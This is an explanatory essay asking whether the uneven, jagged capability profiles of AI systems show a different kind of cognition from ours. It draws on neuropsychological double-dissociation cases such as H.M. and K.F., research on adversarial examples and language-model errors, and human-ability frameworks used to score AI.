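# Dissociations and jagged capability profiles as evidence that AI is a different kind of cognition

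## Double dissociations, capability profiles and cognitive kinds

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Four days later, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) reported that leading AI models still make mistakes on tasks such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. No human mathematician has this combination of abilities, which raises the question of whether such a system has a mind like ours that is unevenly developed, or a different kind of mind.

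Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Several independent checking programs accepted it, and the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. The best systems do still get some elementary questions wrong, but only occasionally. The top five models that Kelly and colleagues tested got 96% to 98% of the elementary questions right on a single attempt.

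For well over a century, neuropsychologists have studied patients who lose one ability after a brain injury but keep another. They use these patterns to try to infer how the mind divides into parts. Some philosophers and scientists now reason about AI in a similar way and have borrowed much of the vocabulary.

### Why one patient is not enough

*Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research* (Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2003) traces the basic idea of double dissociation to the physician Bouillaud, who held in 1825 that two activities are functionally separate if injury can disrupt either one without the other. The neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber gave the first clear working definition in 1955.

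Teuber began from the fact that damage to the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, impairs visual discrimination, the ability to tell things apart by sight. A patient with such damage who can still tell things apart by touch shows a single dissociation, meaning that one individual does well on one task and badly on another. Teuber pointed out that this doesn't establish that the temporal lobes serve vision in particular, because the visual task might just be the more vulnerable of the two, so that any damage to a shared faculty would show up there first.

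Experiments on rats had already shown how this can happen. The philosopher Martin Davies, in *Double Dissociation* (2010), cites Karl Lashley's finding that destroying more than 15% of a rat's cortex, in any location, seriously disturbed its running of a complex maze, while destroying as much as 50% left its running of a simpler maze unaffected. Less damage was enough to disrupt the harder task, which is no reason to infer that rats have one brain system for hard mazes and another for easy ones.

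Teuber's remedy was to look for a second patient with the opposite pattern. In a double dissociation, patient A does well on one task (touch, say) and badly on another (vision), while patient B does the reverse. If vision were only harder, demanding more of a common faculty than touch does, anyone with enough damage to fail at touch should also fail at vision, but patient B does not. It is more likely that the two injuries damaged different things.

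Teuber wanted to know where in the brain each function lies, so his definition also required the two patients to have damage in different places. Cognitive neuropsychology, which developed in the 1960s, dropped that requirement. Its practitioners ask what components the mind has, regardless of where in the brain they are. They also claim less for the method than Teuber, who called double dissociation the route to "conclusive proof". Davies treats the argument as an inference to the best available explanation, which a better explanation could overturn, and critics have proposed several alternatives.

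### H.M. and K.F.

The best-known example concerns memory. Henry Molaison, long known in the scientific literature as H.M., had epileptic seizures that heavy medication did not control. The surgeon William Scoville removed parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides of his brain. The operation eased the seizures but left H.M. unable to form lasting memories of new facts and events. *Loss of recent memory after bilateral hippocampal lesions* (1957), by Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner, describes the case.

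H.M.'s short-term memory survived. *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M.*, a review of famous neurological cases, reports that he could hold on to information for about 30 seconds. In the Digit Span test, the examiner reads out a string of digits for the patient to repeat. Davies gives H.M.'s scores as six forward and five backward, which is intact performance.

Most memory researchers of the 1960s believed that new information entered a short-term store and could reach long-term memory only from there. On this theory, long-term memory needs everything that short-term memory needs, plus something more. H.M.'s case alone gave no reason to abandon the theory, because the surgeon could have removed the "something more" and left the rest working.

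K.F. had suffered a severe head injury that damaged his left parietal lobe. Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described him in papers of 1969 and 1970. When he heard two digits, he could recall only the first, and he also did poorly with letters and words. Yet he scored normally on a standard test of learning and remembering pairs of words. When Warrington first suggested that a patient might have this combination, Shallice told her it was "theoretically impossible". He was right under the single-route theory, which held that information enters long-term memory only through short-term memory. With K.F.'s short-term memory so impaired, almost nothing should have reached long-term memory, so his normal score meant that information was getting there another way.

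K.F.'s case is evidence against a single route into long-term memory. H.M.'s injury spared what K.F. had lost, so his case supplies the other half of the argument for two partly independent systems. Taken at face value, the test results rule out the claim that everything bound for long-term memory must pass through the store that Digit Span measures, which holds spoken verbal material. They don't rule out a theory in which material first enters some other temporary store. Davies accordingly says that K.F. "shifted the balance of support" between theories, but does not call the matter proved.

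Other patients have since shown K.F.'s pattern. *Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory* describes J.B., a secretary who could repeat only two or three items after an operation to remove a brain tumour, but whose intelligence, speech and verbal long-term memory were normal. *A double dissociation between memory span and word processing among neurological patients* (Bormann, Seyboth and colleagues, 2025) cites a literature search that found 20 such patients between 1969 and 2015, and adds nine new patients.

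They compared these nine with a tenth patient, H.S., who had roughly the opposite problem. H.S. could name only 10 of 20 pictures, while each of the nine named at least 18. But H.S. correctly repeated 39 of 60 lists of digits, and the nine averaged 24. This contrast is less clean than the one between H.M. and K.F. Healthy people averaged 55 lists, so H.S. had lost some short-term memory too, and the best of the nine repeated 35, only four fewer than H.S.

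Even the famous double dissociation between H.M. and K.F. is slightly less clean than it first appeared. *A cognitive nose*, a review of research on memory for smells, notes that patients with damage like H.M.'s often have a short-term memory impairment too, though a milder one. Bormann and colleagues report that nearly everyone with K.F.'s condition has trouble learning new word forms, so some kinds of long-term learning seem to depend on the short-term store. Logie (2026) writes in *The status and interpretation of neuropsychological evidence* that the debate over whether verbal short-term and long-term memory are distinct has lasted more than six decades.

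### What the method takes for granted

To get from two injured people to a conclusion about everybody's memory, one has to assume a good deal. Davies lists three working assumptions.

Modularity is the assumption that the normal mind consists of somewhat independent components. If memory had no separate components, an injury could not have removed one part of K.F.'s memory and spared another. The components need not be isolated from each other. Davies compares them to the parts of a stereo system, each of which makes its own contribution to the system's performance.

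The subtractivity assumption is that brain damage can impair or delete components but cannot add new ones. This allows a researcher to attribute K.F.'s normal long-term memory to a route he had before his injury. If his brain had instead built a new route during recovery, his case would not be evidence about the uninjured mind. Patients do find workarounds, but Davies holds that these are consistent with the assumption as long as they use old components in a new way.

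Another assumption is universality, that all undamaged human minds share one functional architecture. People may differ in how well a component works, but not in whether they have it. Researchers need this assumption to combine the evidence from H.M. and K.F., because it lets them treat the two patients' minds as damaged versions of the same design. Some objections to evidence from patients like K.F. target this assumption. Bormann and colleagues report the suspicion that such rare patients may have had an atypical organization of language, in which case we could learn little about other people from their scores.

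A comparison between a person and an AI system lacks some of this support. The AI system has not lost anything through injury. Universality is an assumption about human minds, and it leaves open whether a machine shares their design. How far the reasoning applies to a machine depends partly on what kind of thing the machine is and how it acquired its abilities.

### How a language model learns

Most of the systems in this debate are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* explains that a language model is a neural network, a program that simulates many layers of highly simplified neurons. The network stores what it learns in training as weights, the numerical strengths of the connections between neurons. OpenAI's GPT-3, an early example, had about 175 billion weights.

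In the main phase of training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "a lower grade than he", for example, "deserved" should get a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. A separate training program then works out how each weight contributed to the error and adjusts the weights slightly to make the word that came next more probable. Developers repeat this over an enormous number of web pages, books and transcripts.

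The result is good at continuing text but is not yet a good assistant. Developers therefore train it further on conversations, following instructions and writing code. They also ask workers to pick the best of several answers, and use those preferences for more training.

Further training of this sort on a smaller, more specialized set of examples is called fine-tuning. It changes the model's weights, so its effects persist in every later conversation. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged. The user puts information or worked examples into the prompt, the text the model receives as input, and the model uses them to produce its answer. Suppose a developer wants a model to answer questions about an invented town whose mayor is called Ada. The developer can fine-tune the model on sentences about Ada, or can write at the top of the prompt that Ada is the mayor, in which case the fact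 is available only as long as the prompt is. Anyone who reports that a language model can or cannot learn something should say which of the two methods they tested.

### Jagged profiles

A capability profile is a system's levels of performance across a set of tasks or abilities. People have them too, and a school report is a rough example. A profile is jagged when its peaks and troughs differ markedly from those of a human reference group.

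The word "jagged" entered the discussion in 2023, when Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and seven colleagues published a field experiment on professionals using AI at work. They described a "jagged technological frontier", meaning that AI does some tasks easily but can't do others that look about as difficult. In July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, proposed "jagged intelligence" for the strange fact that the best language models could solve complex mathematical problems but got very simple ones wrong. His example was a model that had just failed to say whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Mollick replied within minutes, pointing out the earlier paper, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across the phrase before. *Phrase: Jagged Intelligence* (O'Toole, 2026), a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, reproduces their exchange.

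In a passage quoted by Metz (2026) in *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*, Karpathy specified that he meant successes and failures "by human standards". Later users of the term often leave out this qualification, but jaggedness is a relation between two profiles. If language models were the reference group, people would look jagged, because they count mugs effortlessly but remember text very poorly.

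An AI profile looks odd mostly because of how its abilities pair up. In humans, skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things, but in AI it often doesn't, according to The Yale Review. Bates and colleagues show why this matters with two invented cases, Fred and Charlie. Charlie has extreme scores on two measures, while Fred is fairly close to average on both. If the measures are unrelated, Charlie is the unusual one. But if they have a correlation of 0.90, Charlie's two extreme scores may fit the expected pattern, and Fred becomes the unusual one because his two scores don't match.

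The same goes for the mathematics and the mugs. Many people are bad at mathematics and a few are extraordinarily good at it, so neither is puzzling alone. But almost anyone who can do research mathematics can also count mugs, so a system that can do the first but not the second needs an explanation.

A human-AI dissociation occurs when a human group does well on one task and badly on another, and an AI system shows the reverse. For the best current models, "badly" may only mean "unreliably", so the strength of the dissociation depends on the standard one sets. Where the pattern holds, no single ranking of tasks from easy to hard fits both the humans and the AI system. This counts against treating intelligence as a single scale with AI somewhere above or below us, but it doesn't settle whether AI is a different kind of cognition.

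### Degree and kind

A dim light bulb and a bright one differ in degree, because both give light by heating a wire with a current. A candle can be as bright as the dim bulb and still differ from it in kind, because it makes light in a different way. This matters when we generalize from one case to others. Someone who learns that one bulb goes dark in a power cut can safely expect the same of other bulbs, but would be wrong to expect it of a candle.

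A cognitive kind is likewise a group of minds or mental capacities whose members share properties for a common underlying reason, so that what researchers learn about some members holds for the rest. The universality assumption in effect assumes that undamaged human minds form a cognitive kind, at least in their basic architecture. Psychologists need this assumption to draw conclusions from K.F. about the memory of people who have never had a head injury.

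Whether AI systems belong in that grouping has practical consequences. A person who passes the bar exam can usually do much else that a lawyer needs to do, and examiners rely on that. But The Yale Review notes that tests designed for people make unstated assumptions, including that the candidate has not memorized large portions of the internet. If a language model gets its score by different means, the score may predict little about what else the model can do.

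The answer may differ from one ability to another, because the definition covers capacities as well as whole minds. A language model could process grammar much as people do, and so belong to the same cognitive kind as us in that respect, while doing arithmetic by a method no human uses.

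## The case that AI's uneven abilities reveal a different kind of cognition

The term "strange intelligence" comes from Kendra Chilson, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside. Her supervisor, Eric Schwitzgebel, described her idea in a blog post, *Strange Intelligence, Strange Philosophy* (2023). She proposed that we stop sorting AI systems into subhuman, human-level and superhuman, and expect them to keep combining serious deficits with superhuman skills. Chilson and Schwitzgebel developed the idea into a full argument in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026).

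### Against a single scale

They criticize the "linear model" of intelligence, which ranks all intelligent beings, at least roughly, on one scale. Narrow AI, such as a chess program, is at the bottom. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches humans at most cognitive tasks, is higher, and superintelligence, which outdoes humans at practically everything, is at the top. Predictions of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design ever better AI systems, sometimes rely on this model too, because intelligence can grow exponentially only if one can measure it as a single quantity.

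Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that any single scale of intelligence requires arbitrary choices. One would have to list the types of task that call for intelligence, decide how much each one counts, and combine the scores. Two sets of weights could be about equally plausible and still give the same system very different scores, and no fact about intelligence makes either set the correct one. The choice of weights hardly matters for a chess program, which is narrower than a person by almost any measure, but it determines whether a system that does research mathematics and sometimes miscounts coffee mugs ranks above or below us.

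The linear model would be easier to defend if a single capacity lay behind performance in many domains, since one could then measure that capacity. IQ tests are the obvious candidate for measuring it. But language models can already score above the human average on these tests, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel think this clearly does not make them generally intelligent at a human level. Skill at IQ puzzles may correlate with wider abilities in people, but that correlation need not hold for a different kind of test-taker.

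They prefer to define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they count it as more general when it works across a wider range of both. Humans are quite limited by this standard. We can't calculate a hundred digits of pi in our heads or communicate with dolphins by echolocation, and our plans would fail almost at once in most of the universe. Generality varies by degree along a huge number of dimensions, with no sharp line between narrow and general.

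This means a sceptic can't infer from one bizarre mistake that an AI system lacks general intelligence, nor can an enthusiast infer from one excellent test score that it has abilities like ours.

### Savants, human and artificial

In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2026) calls today's language models "savant" systems, meaning that they are superhuman at some things and fall well short of humans at others. Her broader term, "hyperintelligent," covers both savant and superintelligent systems. According to Chilson and Schwitzgebel, she holds that a chatbot would have to become worse at some things to pass for a normal human on ordinary tasks. Anyone who expects AI to go through a humanlike stage before it becomes dangerous may therefore get no warning.

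Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree with the warning but go further. Someone could accept everything Schneider says about savants and still believe in a single scale of intelligence, just as hikers can take different paths up a mountain and all pass the three-quarter mark. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject that scale because they think intelligence has no highest point and no shared levels on the way to one.

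Chilson and Schwitzgebel take human savants as further evidence that great ability in one area need not bring ability in others. The word "savant" recalls people like Kim Peek, an inspiration for the film *Rain Man*, or those who can instantly name the weekday of any date across several decades. Many autistic people dislike the label because it has encouraged a stereotype of them as disabled people with one freakish gift. The scholar Joseph Straus recommends treating savant skills as part of the normal variation in human ability.

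The comparison also creates a problem for the argument that an uneven profile shows a different kind of mind, because Kim Peek's profile was very uneven and he was human. If AI is stranger than a savant, that must be because of how it does things as well as which things it does.

### Outward and inward familiarity

Chilson and Schwitzgebel distinguish familiar intelligence, which resembles ours, from strange intelligence, which doesn't. A system is *outwardly* familiar if it acts as we do on tasks that take intelligence, and *inwardly* familiar if it does so by the same underlying mechanisms. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, measures only outward familiarity.

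An AI system can give the same answers as an expert while using a different method. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes an example in The Yale Review. Researchers trained a neural network to distinguish malignant skin lesions from harmless ones, and it was highly accurate. But it was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if there was a ruler in the picture, because rulers often appeared in the photographs of malignant lesions and not in the others. No dermatologist would treat a ruler as evidence of malignancy. Testing the network on a harmless mole next to a ruler would reveal this difference much better than looking at its correct answers.

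### Mistakes that people cannot see the reason for

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main evidence for inward strangeness is the adversarial example, an input that researchers alter slightly so that an AI system gets it wrong, although a person notices no relevant difference. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner 2020) describes the best-known case, in which a program that had correctly recognized a panda labelled an almost identical picture as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

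Many researchers concluded that such programs had no real grasp of what they were classifying. The paper that introduced the panda example compared them to a Potemkin village, an impressive front with nothing behind it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed instead that the programs rely on real patterns in the pictures that people can't see, and that an adversarial change works by altering those patterns.

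Their theory defines a feature as any function *f* that assigns a number to a picture *x*, such as how furry the thing in it looks. With two possible labels, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the right label, meaning that the average of *y·f(x)* is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after an adversary makes the small change *δ* to each picture that lowers *y·f(x + δ)* the most. Features that are useful but not robust matter here because ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any feature that predicts the label, whether or not a person could see it.

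To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They changed each training photograph very slightly, until an existing classifier put it in a different class, and then relabelled it with that class. A photograph of a dog might now be labelled "cat", although a person would still clearly see a dog. They trained a new classifier on these photographs and tested it on ordinary ones with correct labels.

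With wrong labels chosen at random, the new classifier got 63.3% of the ordinary photographs right. In a harder version, every class had its own fixed wrong label, so that all the dogs were labelled "cat", for example. The classifier still got 43.7%, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. The harder version is stronger evidence because everything a person could see in those training pictures pointed to the wrong answer, so a classifier that learned only from visible features should have done worse than chance. It must have learned from something else in the pictures that also helps to identify real cats and dogs.

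Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that the classifiers respond reasonably to what they detect, "but using an alien reasoning process". They compare adversarial examples to optical illusions. People fall for illusions that might look ridiculous to a creature immune to them, but nobody infers from this that people lack general intelligence.

The experiment is good evidence that some of these errors come from using real information, but weaker evidence that the classifiers perceive things that humans cannot. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples can have other causes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes their account, arguing that if the hidden features were as useful as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone.

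Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, offer a rival explanation. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if the features share neurons, which is called superposition, but features that share neurons interfere with each other. The interference is normally slight, but an attacker can change many unrelated features by tiny amounts so that their combined interference overwhelms the feature that matters. In small artificial networks, more superposition made the networks easier to fool, and training them to resist attacks reduced the superposition. In a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether such training reduces superposition, and the result suggested that it does. If they are right, the panda error still reflects how the network stores information, but the features involved might be ordinary.

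Buckner raises the possibility that the hidden features are artefacts, like the lens flare in a photograph, which can help predict where the sun is but isn't part of the scene. He also reports two studies that make the gap between people and machines look smaller. In one, people who saw altered pictures only briefly made some of the same mistakes as the machines. In the other, people guessed which labels a computer had given to pictures that looked like nonsense, and they did well above chance for most of the pictures.

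### Predicting the errors of language models

Image classifiers are much simpler than today's chatbots, so the argument also needs evidence about language models. Critics can also object that the theory predicts nothing if any failure can be called "strange" after the event. The argument is more convincing if its proponents can predict where a system will go wrong from what is known about how it was developed.

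*Embers of autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) compares language models to the human spine, which evolved in animals that walked on four legs and now gives people back pain because they walk on two. Language models were trained to predict the next word of internet text, a task called autoregression. McCoy and colleagues reasoned that traces of this origin should show when people use the models for something else.

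One of their tests uses a simple cipher called rot-13, which replaces each letter by the one 13 places along in the alphabet. There is exactly one right way to decode a message, so it should make no difference whether the message is a sensible sentence or a jumble of words. McCoy and colleagues expected that it would, for a reason they put in terms of Bayes' rule:

*P*(answer | coded text) ∝ *P*(coded text | answer) × *P*(answer)

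The first term on the right is the probability of this coded text if a given answer is correct. The second is how likely the answer is as a piece of text. For a perfect decoder, the first term is zero for every answer but one, so the second doesn't affect the result. But a neural network's estimates are rarely perfect, and when several answers seem possible, the second term favors the more ordinary text.

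They therefore predicted that models would do better when the right answer is probable text, and better on common tasks than on rare ones of the same difficulty. They also expected the probability of the input to matter, but less often. They tested five models, including GPT-4, on 11 tasks such as counting words, sorting lists and forming acronyms.

GPT-4 decoded 51% of rot-13 messages, in which each letter is shifted 13 places, when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. Its mistakes also tended toward more probable wording. Where the right answer said that names "were chanted for security reasons", GPT-4 wrote that they "were changed". The size of the shift made an even bigger difference. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with each of the shifts people mostly use on the internet (1, 3 and 13 letters), but less than 3% with each of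 the other 22 possible shifts. A person who had worked out how to undo a shift of 13 could presumably undo a shift of 12. The probability of the input had little effect on most tasks, but a large one when the models had to recall public figures' birthdays.

McCoy and colleagues conclude that we should treat language models as "a distinct type of system" and stop evaluating them as if they were humans. A test for people is designed to catch the mistakes people make, so it would miss the difference in a model's performance between a cipher shift of 13 and a shift of 12.

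McCoy and colleagues did not test people on these tasks, so they say they can't make strong claims that these traits make the models qualitatively unlike people. Showing a dissociation between humans and AI requires scores from both, and the study has scores only from the models. People, too, read probable sentences more easily and do better on tasks they have practised. The researchers suspect that the effects would be smaller in people, who can fall back on explicit, step-by-step reasoning.

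Language models have since acquired something like that ability. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was an early model trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers. In a follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy and colleagues gave it some of the same tests. It did much better, and on the original tasks the gap between common and rare versions mostly disappeared. The gap reappeared when they made the tasks harder, for example by asking o1 to sort words that all began with the same letter. o1 also still did worse when the correct answer was improbable. On the rot-13 messages, it got 92% right when the answers were most probable and 47% when they were least probable.

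The amount of text o1 produced while working on a problem showed a similar pattern. The model formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first letters (99.9% against 100%), but used far more text to do so. This suggests that two tasks can differ in difficulty for a system even when its accuracy on them is nearly the same.

o1 is now more than two years old. McCoy and colleagues had already noticed that a version of GPT-4 that could run computer code did much better on their tasks, and a current model that writes a short program to undo a cipher may show no difference in accuracy at all. That would be consistent with their account, which concerns what is harder for a next-word predictor and doesn't claim that any task is impossible. It would, however, make the difference from humans much harder to see in behaviour.

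### The type of failure

Mitchell's essay makes the case using more recent models. She reports that in 2025 researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems, such as mentioning in a problem about picking kiwis that five of them were rather small. Every model they tested did substantially worse on the altered problems. The Yale Review quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that these models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Mitchell argues that bizarre errors like these show that whatever internal models of the world AI systems may have "are not like ours".

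Her argument depends on her observation that in people, one skill often predicts similar ones. This is in slight tension with Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who rely on the psychologist Howard Gardner's view that human intelligence is a collection of fairly separate abilities. The more separate our own abilities are, the less remarkable it is that a machine's are separate too. The two positions are compatible if human skills correlate more strongly within a domain, such as arithmetic, than between domains. In that case, unevenness *within* a domain, as with the kiwis, would be the striking feature of AI, and a system that is good at mathematics and bad at vision would be much weaker evidence of a different kind of cognition.

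In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue that the type of failure matters as well as the number of failures. They asked three leading models of late 2025 to write a small web application for practising chess, with three positions in which the player can give checkmate in one move. The models wrote competent code for a board with draggable pieces, but most often filled it with impossible positions, such as one with Black already in check on White's turn. A novice programmer might have struggled to make the pieces move, but would have checked that the application did what it was meant to do. Mineault and colleagues call the models' failure "alien", though they allow that newer models may get this task right.

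They also have a measure that does not depend on one odd example. The research organization METR estimates the task lengths, in human working time, at which a given model succeeds 80% and 50% of the time. If a model had the same chance of going wrong in every minute of work, the 80% length would be about 0.32 times the 50% length. The ratio has been about 0.2 for models since GPT-4, and it is about 0.04 for people.

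A lower ratio means that success declines more slowly as tasks get longer. The people in the data succeeded at about half of the 90-minute tasks and about 20% of the 16-hour tasks. By the same formula, a typical model that succeeded at half of the 90-minute tasks would succeed at only about 3% of the 16-hour ones. Mineault and colleagues think people's success declines more slowly mainly because they monitor their own work and recover from mistakes.

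Between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Mythos, the 50% length rose from four minutes to 16 hours, while the ratio hardly changed. The later models failed far less often, but their success rate still declined with task length in much the same way. This pattern is better evidence of a lasting difference than any single mistake, which can easily disappear in a new model. The human evidence is weak, though, because the whole human curve is based on two figures from one dataset.

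Mineault and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data and don't regard it as permanent. The data consists mostly of what people write and do, and contains little of the thinking behind it. They call this missing part "cognitive dark matter" and propose to supply it with recordings of brain activity, eye movements and people thinking aloud, in the hope that models trained on such data would fail in more human ways. If that worked, it would show that the alien failures result from how developers train these systems today.

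### How strange is strange?

*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) separates the idea that an AI system has an unusual set of abilities from the bolder idea that its thinking rests on distinctions humans can't draw at all. An uneven capability profile could support the first idea but would do little to support the second, since a system could be excellent at some tasks and poor at others while using ordinary human concepts.

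Chilson and Schwitzgebel sometimes sound equally bold, as when they call AI the strangest intelligence we have encountered. They point out that it has no biological needs or evolutionary history and that its architecture is very different from the brain's. But their definition of strangeness is modest. They mean that AI is unfamiliar, and familiarity depends on similarity, so it comes in degrees. A dog's intelligence is more familiar to us than an octopus's, and an octopus's is more familiar than an AI's, since an octopus also has to find food and a mate.

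Familiarity also depends on who "we" are. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that a typical college student finds the intelligence of someone who can name the weekday of any date less familiar than that of other students. People in rich industrialized countries find a hunter-gatherer's intelligence less familiar than a neighbour's. Yet the universality assumption puts all these people in one cognitive kind. On this definition, then, one mind can be strange to another without being of a different kind, so concluding from AI's strangeness that its cognition is of a different kind from ours requires a further argument.

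## The case that AI shares our kind of cognition, unevenly developed

A person can find AI unfamiliar and still think it has our kind of mind. On this view, a system that proves theorems but miscounts mugs has the same sort of abilities as people, some developed far beyond ours and others weak or missing. The case begins with the fact that people's own abilities are uneven, though the best evidence for it comes from mistakes that people and AI systems share. Several researchers whose findings support this view stop short of holding it themselves.

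### People are jagged too

*On Jaggedness* (2026), an essay on AI's strengths and weaknesses, notes that humans are also jagged relative to each other. A gifted violinist may be hopeless at arithmetic, and a good accountant may get lost in a familiar town, but nobody concludes that they have different kinds of mind. The same is true of savants, whose abilities are even more uneven.

In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro suspects that our usual lists of tasks favour humans, which would hide the gaps in human ability that Chilson and Schwitzgebel point to. We count octopuses as intelligent partly because they can do things people do, such as opening jars and finding their way through mazes. Fish look unintelligent by these measures, but their three-dimensional spatial memory and sensitivity to electromagnetic fields may be real cognitive abilities that our tests miss.

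So an uneven profile alone does not show that a system's cognition is a different kind from ours. But this gives no positive reason to think AI shares our kind of cognition, since AI still combines strengths and weaknesses that hardly ever occur together in people. *On Jaggedness* itself allows that AI might be jagged "in an alien way".

### A human map of AI's abilities

A more direct argument is that categories of human ability are good enough to describe what AI systems can and can't do. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to describe AI systems using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the basis of most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists derived the theory from more than a century of ability tests using factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory divides general intelligence into broad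 abilities, such as visual processing, and divides those into many narrow ones, such as mentally scanning a maze for a path.

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025), on ten broad abilities worth 10 points each, using tasks adapted from tests for people.

| Ability (out of 10) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
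| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total (out of 100) | 27 | 57 |

Some gaps narrowed sharply between the two models, but both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. The tasks include recalling an address the user mentioned earlier in the day or the plot of a film from last weekend. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the deficit as a form of "amnesia", because the system has to relearn its context in every interaction. The profile looks a little like H.M.'s, since GPT-5 got full marks for holding short pieces of text in working memory and had extensive knowledge of the world, but retained nothing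 from earlier interactions.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI can look stranger than it is because developers use a system's strengths to cover for its weaknesses, a practice they call "capability contortions". A model that can't remember a company's computer code from one day to the next can still work on it if someone puts all the code into the prompt each time. A model that recalls facts unreliably can look them up with a search tool. Such a system seems capable until the workaround fails, and people may then wrongly conclude that intelligence is "too jagged to be understood systematically". On this account, the confusing behavior comes from a few ordinary deficits. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an added module could supply the missing memory by continually adjusting the model's weights to take in new experiences.

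One can score almost anything on a human scale, which weakens this argument. A car would score very high on running and zero on jumping, but those scores wouldn't show that it is an athlete who is poor at jumping. The ten abilities, like IQ tests, are based on patterns in how people's scores vary, and those patterns may not hold for AI.

Some of the detailed scores suggest that they may not. Within auditory processing, GPT-5 got full marks for transcribing speech but none for phonetic coding, which includes judging whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme. Most people who can transcribe speech could answer that. A single score for auditory processing hides the kind of odd pairing that makes AI look different. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting the whole profile, since a system could score 90% overall and still be unable to remember anything new.

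### Why shared mistakes count for more than shared successes

A test score reveals little about how the test-taker reached the answers, because many different cognitive processes can produce the same behaviour. Taylor, Bastos and colleagues (2022) call this the many-to-one mapping problem in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*. They recommend that researchers comparing humans, animals and machines look less at whether each one solves a problem and more at its error signature, the characteristic mistakes, biases and limits that point to a particular way of processing information.

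Teachers use similar reasoning to catch cheats. Two pupils who both write that 7 × 8 is 56 have given no sign of a connection, since any sound method leads there. If both write 54, and go on to make the same ten mistakes in the rest of the test, they probably have something in common. The strength of such evidence depends on a ratio:

*P*(pattern | same process) / *P*(pattern | different processes)

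The ratio is close to 1 for correct answers, because different processes would often produce them too, but it can be much higher for an odd mistake.

Some shared weaknesses, however, are only weak evidence of shared cognition. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) reports that language models are worse at repeating digits backward than forward, as H.M. was. Gong and Zhang's *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models* reports that models, like people, do much worse on N-back tasks as *N* increases. In these tasks, the test-taker has to say whether each item matches the one *N* steps earlier. But almost any system with a limited capacity would do worse on tasks with more steps, so these patterns are not much more likely if AI shares our kind of cognition than if it doesn't.

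One objection is that language models may make the same mistakes as people because they copied those mistakes, as a cheating pupil copies a classmate's, rather than because they think like people. The models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which includes human mistakes.

### Logic and belief

Many people accept the argument "All roses are flowers, and some flowers fade quickly, so some roses fade quickly" because its conclusion is true. The argument is invalid, since the flowers that fade quickly might all be tulips. Psychologists call this a content effect, meaning that people reason more reliably when what they know about the world supports the logically correct answer.

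Lampinen and Dasgupta (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, tested language models and people for content effects on three tasks. The first was to judge arguments like the one about roses, and the second was to judge what follows from a given sentence. The third was the Wason selection task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule. People often fail when the rule links letters to numbers, but find it easier when the rule is familiar, such as a minimum age for drinking alcohol. On all three tasks, the models showed many of the same patterns as people and were more accurate when the content supported the logic.

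This error is stronger evidence of shared cognition than a limited memory is, because a program that applied the rules of logic would not be affected by whether an argument was about roses. But copying could also explain the error. McCoy and colleagues' account of GPT-4's trouble with ciphers predicts it too. If a model tends to produce probable text, it will tend to produce believable conclusions, whether or not it reasons as people do.

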